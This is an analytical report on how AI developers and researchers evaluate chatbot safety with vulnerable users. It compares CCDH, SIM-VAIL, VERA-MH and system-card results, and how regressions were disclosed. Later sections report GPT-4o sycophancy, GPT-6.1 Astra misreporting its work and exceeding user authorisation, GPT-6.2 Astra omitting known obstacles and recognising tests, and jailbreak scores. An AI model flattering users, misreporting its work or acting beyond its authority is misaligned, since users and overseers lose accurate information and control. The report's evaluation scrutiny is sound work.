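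The researchers sent each of the 30 prompts to each model 100 times and had a language model grade the answers. In the table, the first figure is the share of harmful answers to the plain prompt, and the second is the share after the follow-up about a presentation.

| Model | Self-harm and suicide | Eating disorders | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4%, 10% | 8.4%, 18% | 9.9%, 8.8% |
| GPT-5 | 12%, 13% | 18%, 34% | 31%, 45% |
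| GPT-5.1 | 44%, 54% | 58%, 83% | 54%, 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29%, 23% | 54%, 52% | 45%, 43% |

GPT-5's six figures average about 26%, half of the 53% that CCDH reported. The rerun also produced lower figures for the headline result in Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. Stamatis and colleagues found that GPT-5 invited the user to continue in 20–65% of answers to the plain prompts, depending on the subject, and in 88–92% after the follow-up. The two groups used different graders and may have used different model snapshots or settings. Whatever the cause, GPT-5 does not consistently give harmful answers half the time, even on CCDH's own questions.

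GPT-5.1 did much worse than GPT-5 on every subject, and GPT-5.2 recovered only part of the loss. Running each prompt 100 times removes most of the luck in a single answer, but ten prompts are a small sample of the questions people ask about a subject. Slingshot had an obvious reason to want OpenAI's models to look worse than Ash, but not to want GPT-5.1 to look worse than GPT-5, so its ranking of OpenAI's versions is more credible than its ranking of Ash.

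The abstract presents the results in a way that favours Ash. For suicide and self-harm, it gives a range of 0.4–11.27% for Ash and 29.0–54.4% for general-purpose models, and calls both "harmful content". The 29.0% figure is for GPT-5.2. The abstract omits the result for the earlier GPT-5, which came much closer to Ash, with harmful answers to only 12% of the plain prompts. Choosing the newest model is defensible, and GPT-5.1 would have looked worse than GPT-5.2.

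The upper figures, 11.27% and 54.4%, show how often a model answered directly in a separate test of 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had sorted by risk. They don't measure harmful content. GPT-5 gave direct answers to nearly all of the nine questions in the two lowest risk groups, and those answers account for about half of its 54.4%. Ash answered the lowest-risk questions directly only about 5% of the time. GPT-5 never directly answered the six questions that clinicians considered most dangerous. So part of the lead that the abstract reports for Ash comes from how rarely it directly answers fairly harmless questions, which OpenAI's own tests would count as a fault.

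Stamatis and colleagues ran two more published tests, one with plainly unsafe requests and one with attempts to talk the model out of its rules over several messages. All the models scored close to 100% on both. The researchers report these scores in the body of the paper but leave them out of the abstract, much as OpenAI left the October declines out of its blog post.

### Simulated patients and nine chatbots

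SIM-VAIL, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, covered more chatbots than any of the other three tests. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used one language model to play a vulnerable user and another to grade the chatbot's replies. They defined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) and six things a user might want, such as agreement with a false belief or encouragement for a risky plan. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times on each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

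The grader scored concerning behaviour from 1 to 10. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored safest, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and xAI's Grok 4 scored worst. Scores tended to rise during a conversation, most steeply with users simulating mania or psychosis.

Newer versions of Claude and GPT generally scored better than older ones, but newer versions of Grok did not. This gives some support to the developers' claims that their updates improve safety, but the test compared successive generations only in these three families. Google's two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were a smaller and a larger model of the same generation, and Meta had only one model in the test.

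SIM-VAIL thus found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, whereas CCDH found the opposite. They could both be right, because they tested different things. CCDH's prompts asked for harmful material. Weilnhammer and colleagues wanted to see whether a chatbot would make things worse through flattery, reassurance or agreement, so they forbade their simulated users to ask for step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. GPT-5 might well be better than GPT-4o at resisting a delusion but also more likely to give out harmful information, so calling either version "safer" overall would hide the difference.

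The paper's affiliations include University College London, Oxford, Sydney, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Microsoft AI. An AISI grant scheme funded the original study. Matthew Nour, the corresponding author, works at Microsoft AI. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, whose models were tested. The study did not test Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot. It is hard to see how these ties would have favoured Claude or hurt Grok.

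#### Can a language model grade this?

Weilnhammer and colleagues recruited 27 doctors in the UK and the US and asked them to rate 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had written each reply. The doctors' ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automated grader's and at 0.41 with each other's, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers concluded that the grader was at least as reliable as an independent clinician.

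The comparison is reasonable, but it is a weak test. If two doctors often disagree about how dangerous the same reply is, matching them doesn't prove that the grader is right. Of the 27 doctors, six were family doctors, three were non-specialists, one was an anaesthetist and 17 didn't give a specialty, so there may have been few psychiatrists among them. A psychiatrist who co-wrote the paper also scored 270 whole conversations and agreed with the grader more closely. The researchers subtracted each doctor's average score before calculating the correlations. This removes differences between strict and lenient raters, but it also means the correlations can't be used to tell whether the automated grader was too lenient overall.

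A more specific worry is that the graders may have favored their own maker's models, since Anthropic's models played the users, did the grading and won. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with OpenAI's GPT-5 as both user and grader. Its score rose from 1.02 to 1.9 (lower is better), which still beat the 3.02 of the runner-up, GPT-5. They concluded that this "rules out" the possibility that Claude won because the graders came from its own family.

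That claim is too strong. The researchers compared Claude's score under OpenAI's auditor and grader with GPT-5's score under Anthropic's. This check doesn't show what GPT-5 would have scored under the OpenAI pair, which might have been better than 1.9. Other evidence in the paper is more reassuring. GPT-5.2 regraded all 810 conversations and agreed closely with the main grader, with a correlation of 0.91. The researchers found no general leniency towards models from the same company, but they did find that models were lenient towards their own replies. The main scores came from Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't one of the nine chatbots, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the individual exchanges, including its own.

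*Nature Medicine* published the referees' reports and the authors' answers, which show how the validation came about. According to the *Peer Review File*, the editors asked for "multiple experts rather than a single assessor", and one referee wrote that the conclusions weren't persuasive without human validation. The authors then recruited the 27 doctors. Another referee doubted that the first draft had shown chatbot and user influencing each other, so the authors ran new experiments. When they replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, the chatbot's later replies also became less concerning. System cards don't include a comparable record of who objected to the first draft and what changed as a result.

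### A safety test from a mental health company

Spring Health, a New York company that provides mental health care, made VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues examined whether the test's automated grades match clinicians' grades. JMIR Publications, which runs peer-reviewed journals, published the paper in June 2026. The paper's lead affiliation is Spring Health, and it also lists Harvard, Berkeley and Yale.

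The researchers simulated 90 conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Three of six clinicians rated each conversation on five questions, including whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it and guided the user to human care. The clinicians recorded a failure to respond to signs of risk in only 4 of 270 ratings. But in 144 ratings, they judged that the chatbot should have asked whether the user was safe or having suicidal thoughts and didn't.

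Any two clinicians agreed on about 83% of the grades. Corrected for chance, this is 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, well above the figure for SIM-VAIL's doctors. The raw 83% is also higher than the 71–77% that OpenAI reported for its clinicians, whose task was probably easier if they only sorted replies into desirable and undesirable. Spring Health gave its raters a 30-item form, training and feedback, which probably explains much of the difference. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, and the paper acknowledges that this may have inflated the agreement and that it is unknown whether outside clinicians would grade the same way.

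The automated graders agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. But they missed 15% to 23% of the grades that the clinicians had marked as having high potential for harm, depending on which language model did the grading. A company that relied on the automated test alone would overlook some serious failures. The researchers had told each simulated user how openly to talk about suicide, but clinicians' impressions matched the instruction in only 36.5% of ratings. This matters because chatbots have the most trouble recognising users who only hint at suicide.

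Spring Health's interest differs from Slingshot's. The paper doesn't include a Spring Health chatbot, and its main text doesn't rank the three models. But the company wrote the standard, under which a chatbot does badly if it fails to direct a user at risk to professional help. Directing users to that help is ordinary clinical advice, and the rubric draws on existing guidelines and public comments, but the advice also benefits a company that sells professional help. An outside group could test whether this financial interest affects the results by having clinicians who don't share it write their own rubric and checking whether the same chatbots fail.

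### What journals ask authors to declare

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Each author fills in a form listing support for the work and relationships from the previous three years, such as grants, consulting fees, patents, and shares or share options. Authors should also describe the funder's role in designing the study, analysing the data, writing the paper and deciding to submit it.

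The form requests more information than an affiliation provides. The affiliations on the Ash preprint show that Slingshot employs four of the six authors, but not whether the other two have consulted for the company or whether any of the six would profit from a rise in its value. Some preprint servers request a declaration of interests, but a preprint can be posted without a referee considering whether those interests affected the analysis.

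A system card is even further from the ICMJE standard. Answers to the ICMJE's questions about the funder's role would tell readers more than a statement that OpenAI has an interest in its own models, which everybody knows. For the October update, OpenAI would have had to explain who chose the tests, whether the managers responsible for the launch could remove a result, and who decided that the blog post would omit the declines. Declarations from the clinicians would have shown whether OpenAI paid them.

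Peer-reviewed papers can also contain useful details that no disclosure form would have produced. Weilnhammer and colleagues state that the study with 27 doctors was part of Microsoft's "standard product development activities" and that each doctor received $65 a session. Bentley and colleagues report that one of their six raters had helped to write the simulated users, so they excluded that person's ratings of how realistic those users were. OpenAI did not say whether any of its own clinicians had helped to create what they rated, though it could have done so in one sentence.

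These rules depend on authors' honesty, and declaring an interest doesn't remove it. Drug companies have worked under them for years, yet bias in sponsored trials has persisted. But a reader who knows about an interest can look for its effects, such as the choice of figures in the Ash abstract.

### Results about models that have gone

OpenAI's complaint that CCDH had tested an outdated version applies to most outside research. Stamatis and colleagues were testing GPT-5.2 by January 2026, but the VERA-MH paper, published in June, and SIM-VAIL, published in August, tested no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5. Weilnhammer and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check the grades but did not include it among the chatbots they tested.

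Some of this delay is useful. The extra experiments that *Nature Medicine*'s referees requested took time, but they made the paper more convincing. The Ash preprint covered newer models, but a good referee would probably have challenged its abstract. If a developer updates its models every few months and a careful study takes most of a year, the developer can nearly always reply that the problem is already fixed.

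The reply may be true, but outsiders can check it only if they can run the same test on the newer model. Stamatis and colleagues had CCDH's prompts, so they could run them on two later versions, and they found no steady improvement. Weilnhammer and colleagues released their conversations and instructions, and Spring Health released its code, so others can repeat both tests on current models. But developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not. SIM-VAIL is less exposed to this than a fixed list of questions because it generates new conversations each time, though a developer could still train on its 30 kinds of user.

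To check a developer's claim of improvement, outsiders also need the old model. In October, OpenAI could run its new tests on the August version because it still had that version. Once a developer withdraws the old model from its API, outsiders can test the new one but can't repeat the comparison. A developer that wanted such checks could keep the old model available for a year or so after the update, if only to researchers.

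Testing through the API also remains a problem. One of SIM-VAIL's referees called it "the only reasonable way to conduct this evaluation", but pointed out that the apps may remember past chats and adapt to the user. A developer could also help by giving researchers access to the model with the app's safeguards switched on.

### What outsiders can't learn without production data

None of these tests used real conversations from ChatGPT. Slingshot had real conversations from its own users, and Stamatis and colleagues searched 20,000 of them for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. A language model checked each conversation four times and flagged 800 as possible cases. Ash's separate safety classifier, which shows users a banner with crisis contacts, had already flagged 456 of these. Psychologists read the other 344 and confirmed 80 cases. In 77 of the 80, Ash itself had given the user crisis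 contacts. In the other three, all about self-harm rather than suicide, the user received none.

Slingshot thus had the same conflict of interest as OpenAI, but it published the count at each step, so readers can redo the arithmetic. For example, the classifier raised 456 alerts and there were 536 real cases, so even if every alert was correct, it missed at least 80 cases, or 15%. The abstract instead reports an overall failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 out of 800 conversations. The 800 include 264 in which the psychologists found no risk. Without those, the rate is 0.56%, which is still low.

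Nobody checked the 19,200 conversations that the language model didn't flag, so the researchers accept that their rate is a minimum. Even if psychologists had read a random 1,000 of those conversations and found no missed cases, the true rate among them could still have been as high as 0.3%, or about 58 conversations. The review was also less thorough in the second half of the study. September conversations went to review if the model flagged them in at least one of four readings, but December conversations needed three flags. All three failures came from September, and the researchers describe them as edge cases, the kind that a grader is likely to flag inconsistently. The stricter threshold may therefore partly explain why the review found no failures in December.

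Outsiders testing ChatGPT have to rely on public conversations, such as those in WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll at OpenAI found that failure rates estimated from these conversations matched the company's real rates only to within about a factor of three on average. Outsiders couldn't have checked this themselves because they didn't have the real rates.

Suppose an outsider uses such conversations to compare two versions of a model, and estimates that the old one fails in 0.3% of conversations and the new one in 0.1%. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the old model's true rate is between 0.1% and 0.9%, and the new one's is between about 0.03% and 0.3%. The update might have cut failures by a factor of 27 or tripled them. The two errors would probably partly cancel, because the same unrepresentative conversations would distort both estimates in the same direction, but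 an outsider can't tell how much without the production data.

Outside researchers would have even more trouble studying rare conversations. By OpenAI's estimate, a million messages would contain only about 100 with possible signs of psychosis or mania if public conversations were like private ones. There would probably be fewer, since people in a crisis may be less willing to share their chats. Suppose researchers found all 100 and wanted to check OpenAI's claim that the October update had reduced failures by 65%. If the failure rate had fallen from 20% to 7%, they would expect 20 failures from the old model and 7 from the new one, enough to detect an improvement but not to measure it well. If it had fallen from 1% to 0.35%, they would expect one failure from the old model and probably none from the new one, too few to show whether the update had helped.

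## New versions that scored worse than the old ones

Sixteen days after publishing its October figures, OpenAI reported that its next default model scored worse than the October version on both of its new tests, but it released the model anyway. Google had made a similar choice with Gemini 2.5 Flash in spring 2025. In other cases, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days in April 2025 and cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

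### GPT-5.1 and the choice of baseline model

GPT-5.1 came in two forms. Instant succeeded the chat model that OpenAI had updated in October, and Thinking reasons for longer before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (12 November 2025) compares Instant's scores with those of two baselines, the August and October snapshots of GPT-5. In the four categories below, Instant scored higher than the August snapshot but lower than the October one. The last two columns give the change in failure rate that the scores imply.

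| Category | August | October | GPT-5.1 Instant | Failures compared with August | Failures compared with October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% | down 84% | up 109% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% | down 82% | up 293% |
| Sexual content | 78.2% | 95.1% | 91.7% | down 62% | up 69% |
| Violent content | 82.9% | 95.3% | 93.8% | down 64% | up 32% |

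The new version failed on mental health 84% less often than the August version but twice as often as the October version. October is the better baseline for judging the release, because that version had been ChatGPT's default for 40 days and was the one most users were about to lose. OpenAI deserves credit for including the October results, because it could have truthfully reported only the improvement since August.

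The company's wording made the new model look better than its table did. In October, it had led with a "65–80%" fall in the failure rate. In November, it reported a "slight regression" on mental health and emotional reliance, which fairly describes a drop of four to six points. But the failure rate on emotional reliance had nearly quadrupled. When scores are high, a small change in points can be a large relative change in the failure rate, so a company that switches between the two measures can make its gains look bigger than its losses.

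Compared with October, GPT-5.1 Instant's score rose in seven of 13 categories and fell in five. It also resisted jailbreaks much better (97.6%, up from 85.0%). Whether it was safer overall depends on how much weight to give users in distress compared with, say, targets of harassment.

The Thinking model's results were less mixed, with lower scores than GPT-5 Thinking in ten categories and higher scores in two. If each category were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. OpenAI called the models' safety "comparable" to their predecessors' and acknowledged "light regressions" on harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content. It didn't single out sexual content involving minors, where the failure rate rose from 4.7% to 9.9%.

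The Thinking model's mental health score rose from 46.6% to 68.4%, but whether that is an improvement also depends on the baseline, because the October version of the Instant model had scored 94.4%. OpenAI had announced in September that it would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which now scored much lower on this test than the Instant model. The addendum mentions routing to "specific safer models" as a possible safeguard but doesn't name them.

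#### Offline declines beside early live results

OpenAI also reported early results from A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. GPT-5.1 Instant appeared slightly better than the October version on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance with high confidence, although its offline score had fallen. OpenAI gave no numbers for these results.

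The disagreement could be genuine. OpenAI explains that its offline conversations are typically very long and contain bad replies from past models, so they test whether a new model will continue in the same way. The October documents hadn't mentioned this. Most real conversations don't start with such a history. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts have been poor at predicting changes in real use, which gives the company some reason to discount an offline decline and just as much reason to discount the offline gains of October.

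A small A/B test can't reliably show whether a new version is worse, though. Suppose the real failure rate in mental health conversations doubled from 2% to 4%. OpenAI would need about 1,100 relevant messages from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It estimates that one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, so it would need roughly 11 million messages per version. With fewer, a model that had got worse could easily appear slightly better. OpenAI admitted that the error bars were wide and said it would keep measuring after launch, but it gave no online results for these categories in the next system card.

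The addendum also didn't show the decline in self-harm safety that outsiders found. Both of GPT-5.1 Instant's self-harm scores improved slightly, and its A/B results on self-harm were neutral. Stamatis and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gave harmful answers to their self-harm prompts far more often than GPT-5 did. They asked direct questions through the API and may have tested a different form of the model, so both results could be right. But the company's willingness to publish bad scores doesn't help with failures that its tests don't catch.

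### The same tests in later system cards

As promised, OpenAI added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard tests. The table shows every figure it gave for its default models up to March 2026.

| Test and date of report | August version | October version | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, October 2025 | 27% | 92% | – | – | – |
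| Mental health, November 2025 | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% | – | – |
| Mental health, December 2025 | – | – | 88.3% | 99.5% | – |
| Mental health, March 2026 (new test) | – | – | 83.2% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Emotional reliance, October 2025 | 50% | 97% | – | – | – |
| Emotional reliance, November 2025 | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% | – | – |
| Emotional reliance, December 2025 | – | – | 94.5% | 93.8% | – |
| Emotional reliance, March 2026 (new test) | – | – | 94.5% | 95.2% | 99.2% |

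The August version's score on emotional reliance rose from 50% in October to 68.8% in November, although the model was the same and the test had the same name. If the test still had more than 1,000 conversations, chance would rarely move a score by more than about four points, so OpenAI must have changed the conversations, the grader or the settings. The October version also went from scoring lower than the August version on extremism in OpenAI's October addendum to scoring higher in November, at 97.8% against 92.2%. Its gain on users' stated self-harm intent disappeared in November, when both versions scored 89.3%.

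OpenAI didn't explain any of these changes. In a blog note titled *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, Willison complained that OpenAI's document gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests measured. Readers can still compare scores within one document if OpenAI tested every model in it the same way, but they shouldn't compare scores across documents.

In December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2 and dropped the October version from the main table. OpenAI wrote that the new models did especially well on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 95.5%, up from its predecessor's 78.5%, but GPT-5.2 Instant scored 93.8%, down from 94.5%. The drop may well be noise. Still, two updates in a row had scored below the October version's 98.6%, a figure readers could find only in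 the previous card. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* repeated the claim of higher scores on all three subjects.

OpenAI brought back the October version only in the table of jailbreak results. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 87.8%, well below GPT-5.1 Instant's 97.6%, but OpenAI pointed out that this was still above the October version's 85.0%. OpenAI therefore included the older baseline where the new model beat it but not where the new model would have lost. This may be an accident of how staff assembled the tables, but a fixed set of baselines would remove the suspicion that OpenAI chose them to favor the new model.

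For the jailbreak comparison, OpenAI said that it had removed the examples on which all its models were consistently safe, which should lower every score. Yet the figures for GPT-5.1 Instant and the October version are identical to those in the November card. Either OpenAI had already used the filtered set in November without saying so, or the December table compares GPT-5.2 Instant's score on hard examples with the older models' scores on an easier mixture, in which case its decline would be smaller than it looks. OpenAI blamed some of the errors on the grader and said that the rest appeared to be a real regression on requests for illicit help.

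GPT-5.2 Instant also scored lower on hate, from 89.7% to 80.2%, and on harassment, from 83.6% to 77.0%. Its largest gain among the card's content categories was on mental health, where the failure rate dropped from 11.7% to 0.5%.

By March, scores on the old tests were too high to show much further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) replaced the prepared mental health conversations with simulated users who respond to whatever the model writes. This is probably a better test of long conversations, but its results can't be compared with the earlier ones, because the old tests scored only the final reply and the new ones measure the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy. OpenAI reran the new tests on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 but not on the October version, so nobody outside the company can tell whether any later model has matched that version on emotional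 reliance.

OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.3 Instant scored worse than GPT-5.2 Instant in several areas. Its score fell from 92.6% to 86.6% on sexual content and from 92.3% to 89.5% on self-harm. On OpenAI's health test, the model handled emergencies worse, scoring 10.1% lower on criteria for when to ask for more context before referring the user to care. OpenAI said that live trials had shown no increase in bad replies about self-harm, and that it would investigate why this differed from the test result.

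The drop on graphic violence was larger, from 85.2% to 78.1%, but OpenAI described it as having low statistical significance. If that means it missed the usual 5% standard, and the two models were tested on separate samples, each sample had at most about 230 conversations. Readers would not have to estimate this if OpenAI published the number of conversations beside each score. This time the press noticed the disclosed declines. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations* led with the model's accuracy but quoted OpenAI's sentence about the regressions on sexual content and self-harm.

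By September 2026, OpenAI had moved the tests again. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the simulated mental health conversations in the chapter on health, apart from its other tests of disallowed content.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash: a decline that grew

Google publishes less detail than OpenAI about ordinary content safety. It reports only how each new model's scores differ from those of the one before. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports that the preview dated 17 April 2025 had 4.1% more policy violations than Gemini 2.0 Flash on text prompts and 9.6% more on prompts with images. The version released for general use in June did even worse, with increases of 8.7% and 12.9%.

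Google calls these "absolute" percentages, by which it presumably means percentage points. A rise of 8.7 points could take the rate of violations from 1% to 9.7% or from 30% to 38.7%, and Google doesn't say which is closer. It also combines six kinds of harm in each figure, including the promotion of suicide, bad medical advice and sexually explicit text. OpenAI's table of 13 categories lets readers see which kinds of harm got worse.

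Google gave two explanations for the worse results. It had trained the new model to follow instructions more closely, so the model was more willing to answer prompts that earlier models had wrongly refused. Staff also read the flagged replies and found that they were "overwhelmingly" false positives or "not egregious", mostly sexually suggestive or hateful passages in creative work such as historical fiction.

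The explanation about instructions fits Google's other results, since the score for following instructions safely rose by 33.5% over the same period. The explanation about false positives needs more support. If a grader wrongly flags five in every hundred replies from each model, the errors cancel out in the comparison, so false positives can produce a rise only if the new model triggers more of them. That is possible here, because a grader is more likely to misread a villain's speech than a refusal to write one. Google would have to check the old model's flagged replies in the same way to show this, and it doesn't say whether it did.

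Google also had evaluators outside the model's development team run a second set of tests, using prompts the team never saw. It reported that safety in these "assurance evaluations" was "similar" to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Hiding the prompts prevents developers from training to the test, so these results could be better evidence than the first set, but Google gave figures only for the declines in the first set. Google calls the assurance evaluations independent, though the evaluators work for the company. In the model card, it lists the model's main safety limitation as a tone that can seem "preachy".

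Google's declines were public by that spring, when Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* mentioned them at the launch of OpenAI's Safety evaluations hub. But the larger declines appear in a model card that Google updated on 26 June, ten weeks after the preview. A company can release a model to users before finishing its documentation by calling the release a preview. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google published a six-page card for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after making it publicly available. Google had relied on its tests of Pro to conclude that Flash was unlikely to have dangerous capabilities.

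Google published the preview's decline, but a bigger one followed two months later. Google then used the lower-scoring model as the baseline for its successor. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports text violations 3.1% lower than for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports a further 3.9% drop. Google marks both as improvements. If the earlier increase and these two drops are all in percentage points on comparable tests, violations are still 1.7 points higher than for Gemini 2.0 Flash. That total is only a rough guide, because Google warns that it revises its tests between cards. Google could compare the models directly by running the current test on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

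### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, a week after the date of the Gemini preview, OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that had no bad scores. It finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th, staff could see that the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

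OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explained how this had happened. The company's offline evaluations "generally looked good", and the users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but managers chose to rely on the evaluation and A/B test results.

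None of the numbers measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but the release process had no test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also ran tests for problems such as deception, but used them to track progress, not to block releases.

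The A/B test was also badly suited to catching the problem, because OpenAI judged the update partly by the same kind of user rating it had used in training. The update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People often like being flattered, so training on their ratings can make a model more flattering, and the flattery will then raise its score in a test that relies on their ratings. A larger A/B test would have had the same bias and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

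Disclosure before launch would have done little good here, since OpenAI had no poor score to disclose. It published less than usual because it considered the update minor and wrote system cards only for big launches. Its later disclosure was more useful. OpenAI admitted that managers had overruled testers' doubts, and without that admission outsiders would probably have blamed the tests alone.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its release tests, to invite some users to try models early, and to list known limitations even for small updates. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, including when the only evidence is testers' impressions or imperfect measurements, and "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

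OpenAI has kept part of this commitment. The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, included a sycophancy score, and the GPT-5.1 addendum lists limitations of the kind OpenAI had said it would provide. But the cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant include no sycophancy score, even though OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than its predecessor. OpenAI may still run the test without publishing the result.

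GPT-5.1 was also an early test of the promise about blocking launches. OpenAI had named emotional reliance as one of the problems in its account of April, and GPT-5.1 Instant did worse on it both offline and, with low confidence, in the A/B test. OpenAI launched the model anyway. This didn't strictly break the promise, because the company had never said how bad a result had to be to block a launch, and the model was still far better than the August version. But it suggests that the promise left managers about as free as before.

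### GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled on results nobody has seen

On 28 September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, part of its Astra line of models for long, complicated tasks that an AI agent carries out with little supervision. According to Rai's (2026) account of that report, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

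According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said that the model had done worse than the previous version in two unnamed safety evaluations. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI would keep the underlying model for later versions, look for the cause of the problem and use further training to reward better behaviour. All these articles rest largely on one newspaper's interview with one OpenAI executive, so their agreement doesn't count as confirmation.

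Jain's account of the cause resembles Google's. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the new model was less prone to "laziness", meaning stopping before a task was finished, but that OpenAI found it hard to make a model push through obstacles without also exceeding its limits. GPT-5.2 Thinking had shown a milder version of this trade-off. When OpenAI asked it about charts with the images removed and required a strict answer format, it made up an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI attributed this partly to the model's stricter obedience to instructions. In these cases, the decline came from a quality customers pay for, which makes it harder for a company to fix and more tempting to excuse.

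OpenAI gave up a planned product the day before its annual developer conference, so it would be unfair to dismiss the cancellation as publicity. But it also had reasons to want to look careful. Its agents had broken into outside systems that summer, it had just paused some training, and, as Engadget notes, Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight. Outsiders can't weigh these motives against the evidence, because the reports of the cancellation included no scores, test descriptions or pass mark. The model has no system card because it wasn't released, so there is less data on this decision than on the routine launch of GPT-5.1, even though this decision might reveal the most about OpenAI's standards.

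Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before its rival Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation. OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access.

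According to OpenAI's summary of its safety results, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", apparently about this behaviour. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported its work less accurately than its predecessor, then released a model that was also worse in at least one aspect of reporting. The second decline may have been much smaller, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare the two without results for GPT-6.1 Astra.

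OpenAI also disclosed in the same summary that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and that it had adjusted what they would refuse, which thezvi describes as a partial fix. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This makes every such comparison between versions less reliable, because a model that behaves better when it detects a test can match the old version's score while being less safe in use. thezvi concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That may be too pessimistic, since a model could notice a test and behave the same way regardless, but the scores alone can't rule out a decline in safety.

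### How large a decline should stop a release?

OpenAI and Google both write as though they have a standard. OpenAI refers to a "safety bar" in its account of the GPT-4o update, and Jain spoke of a bar for GPT-6.1 Astra. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI reports that staff examined the failures on images about self-harm, found that the grader had made mistakes, and concluded that the model "meets safety launch requirements". It doesn't state the requirements. Google says that its Responsibility and Safety Council approved Gemini 2.5 Flash, but doesn't say what results would have led the council to refuse.

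OpenAI publishes thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and crossing one triggers extra safeguards. The thresholds don't cover a model that becomes somewhat worse at talking to people in distress, and none of the cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Instant or Gemini 2.5 Flash sets a limit on such declines.

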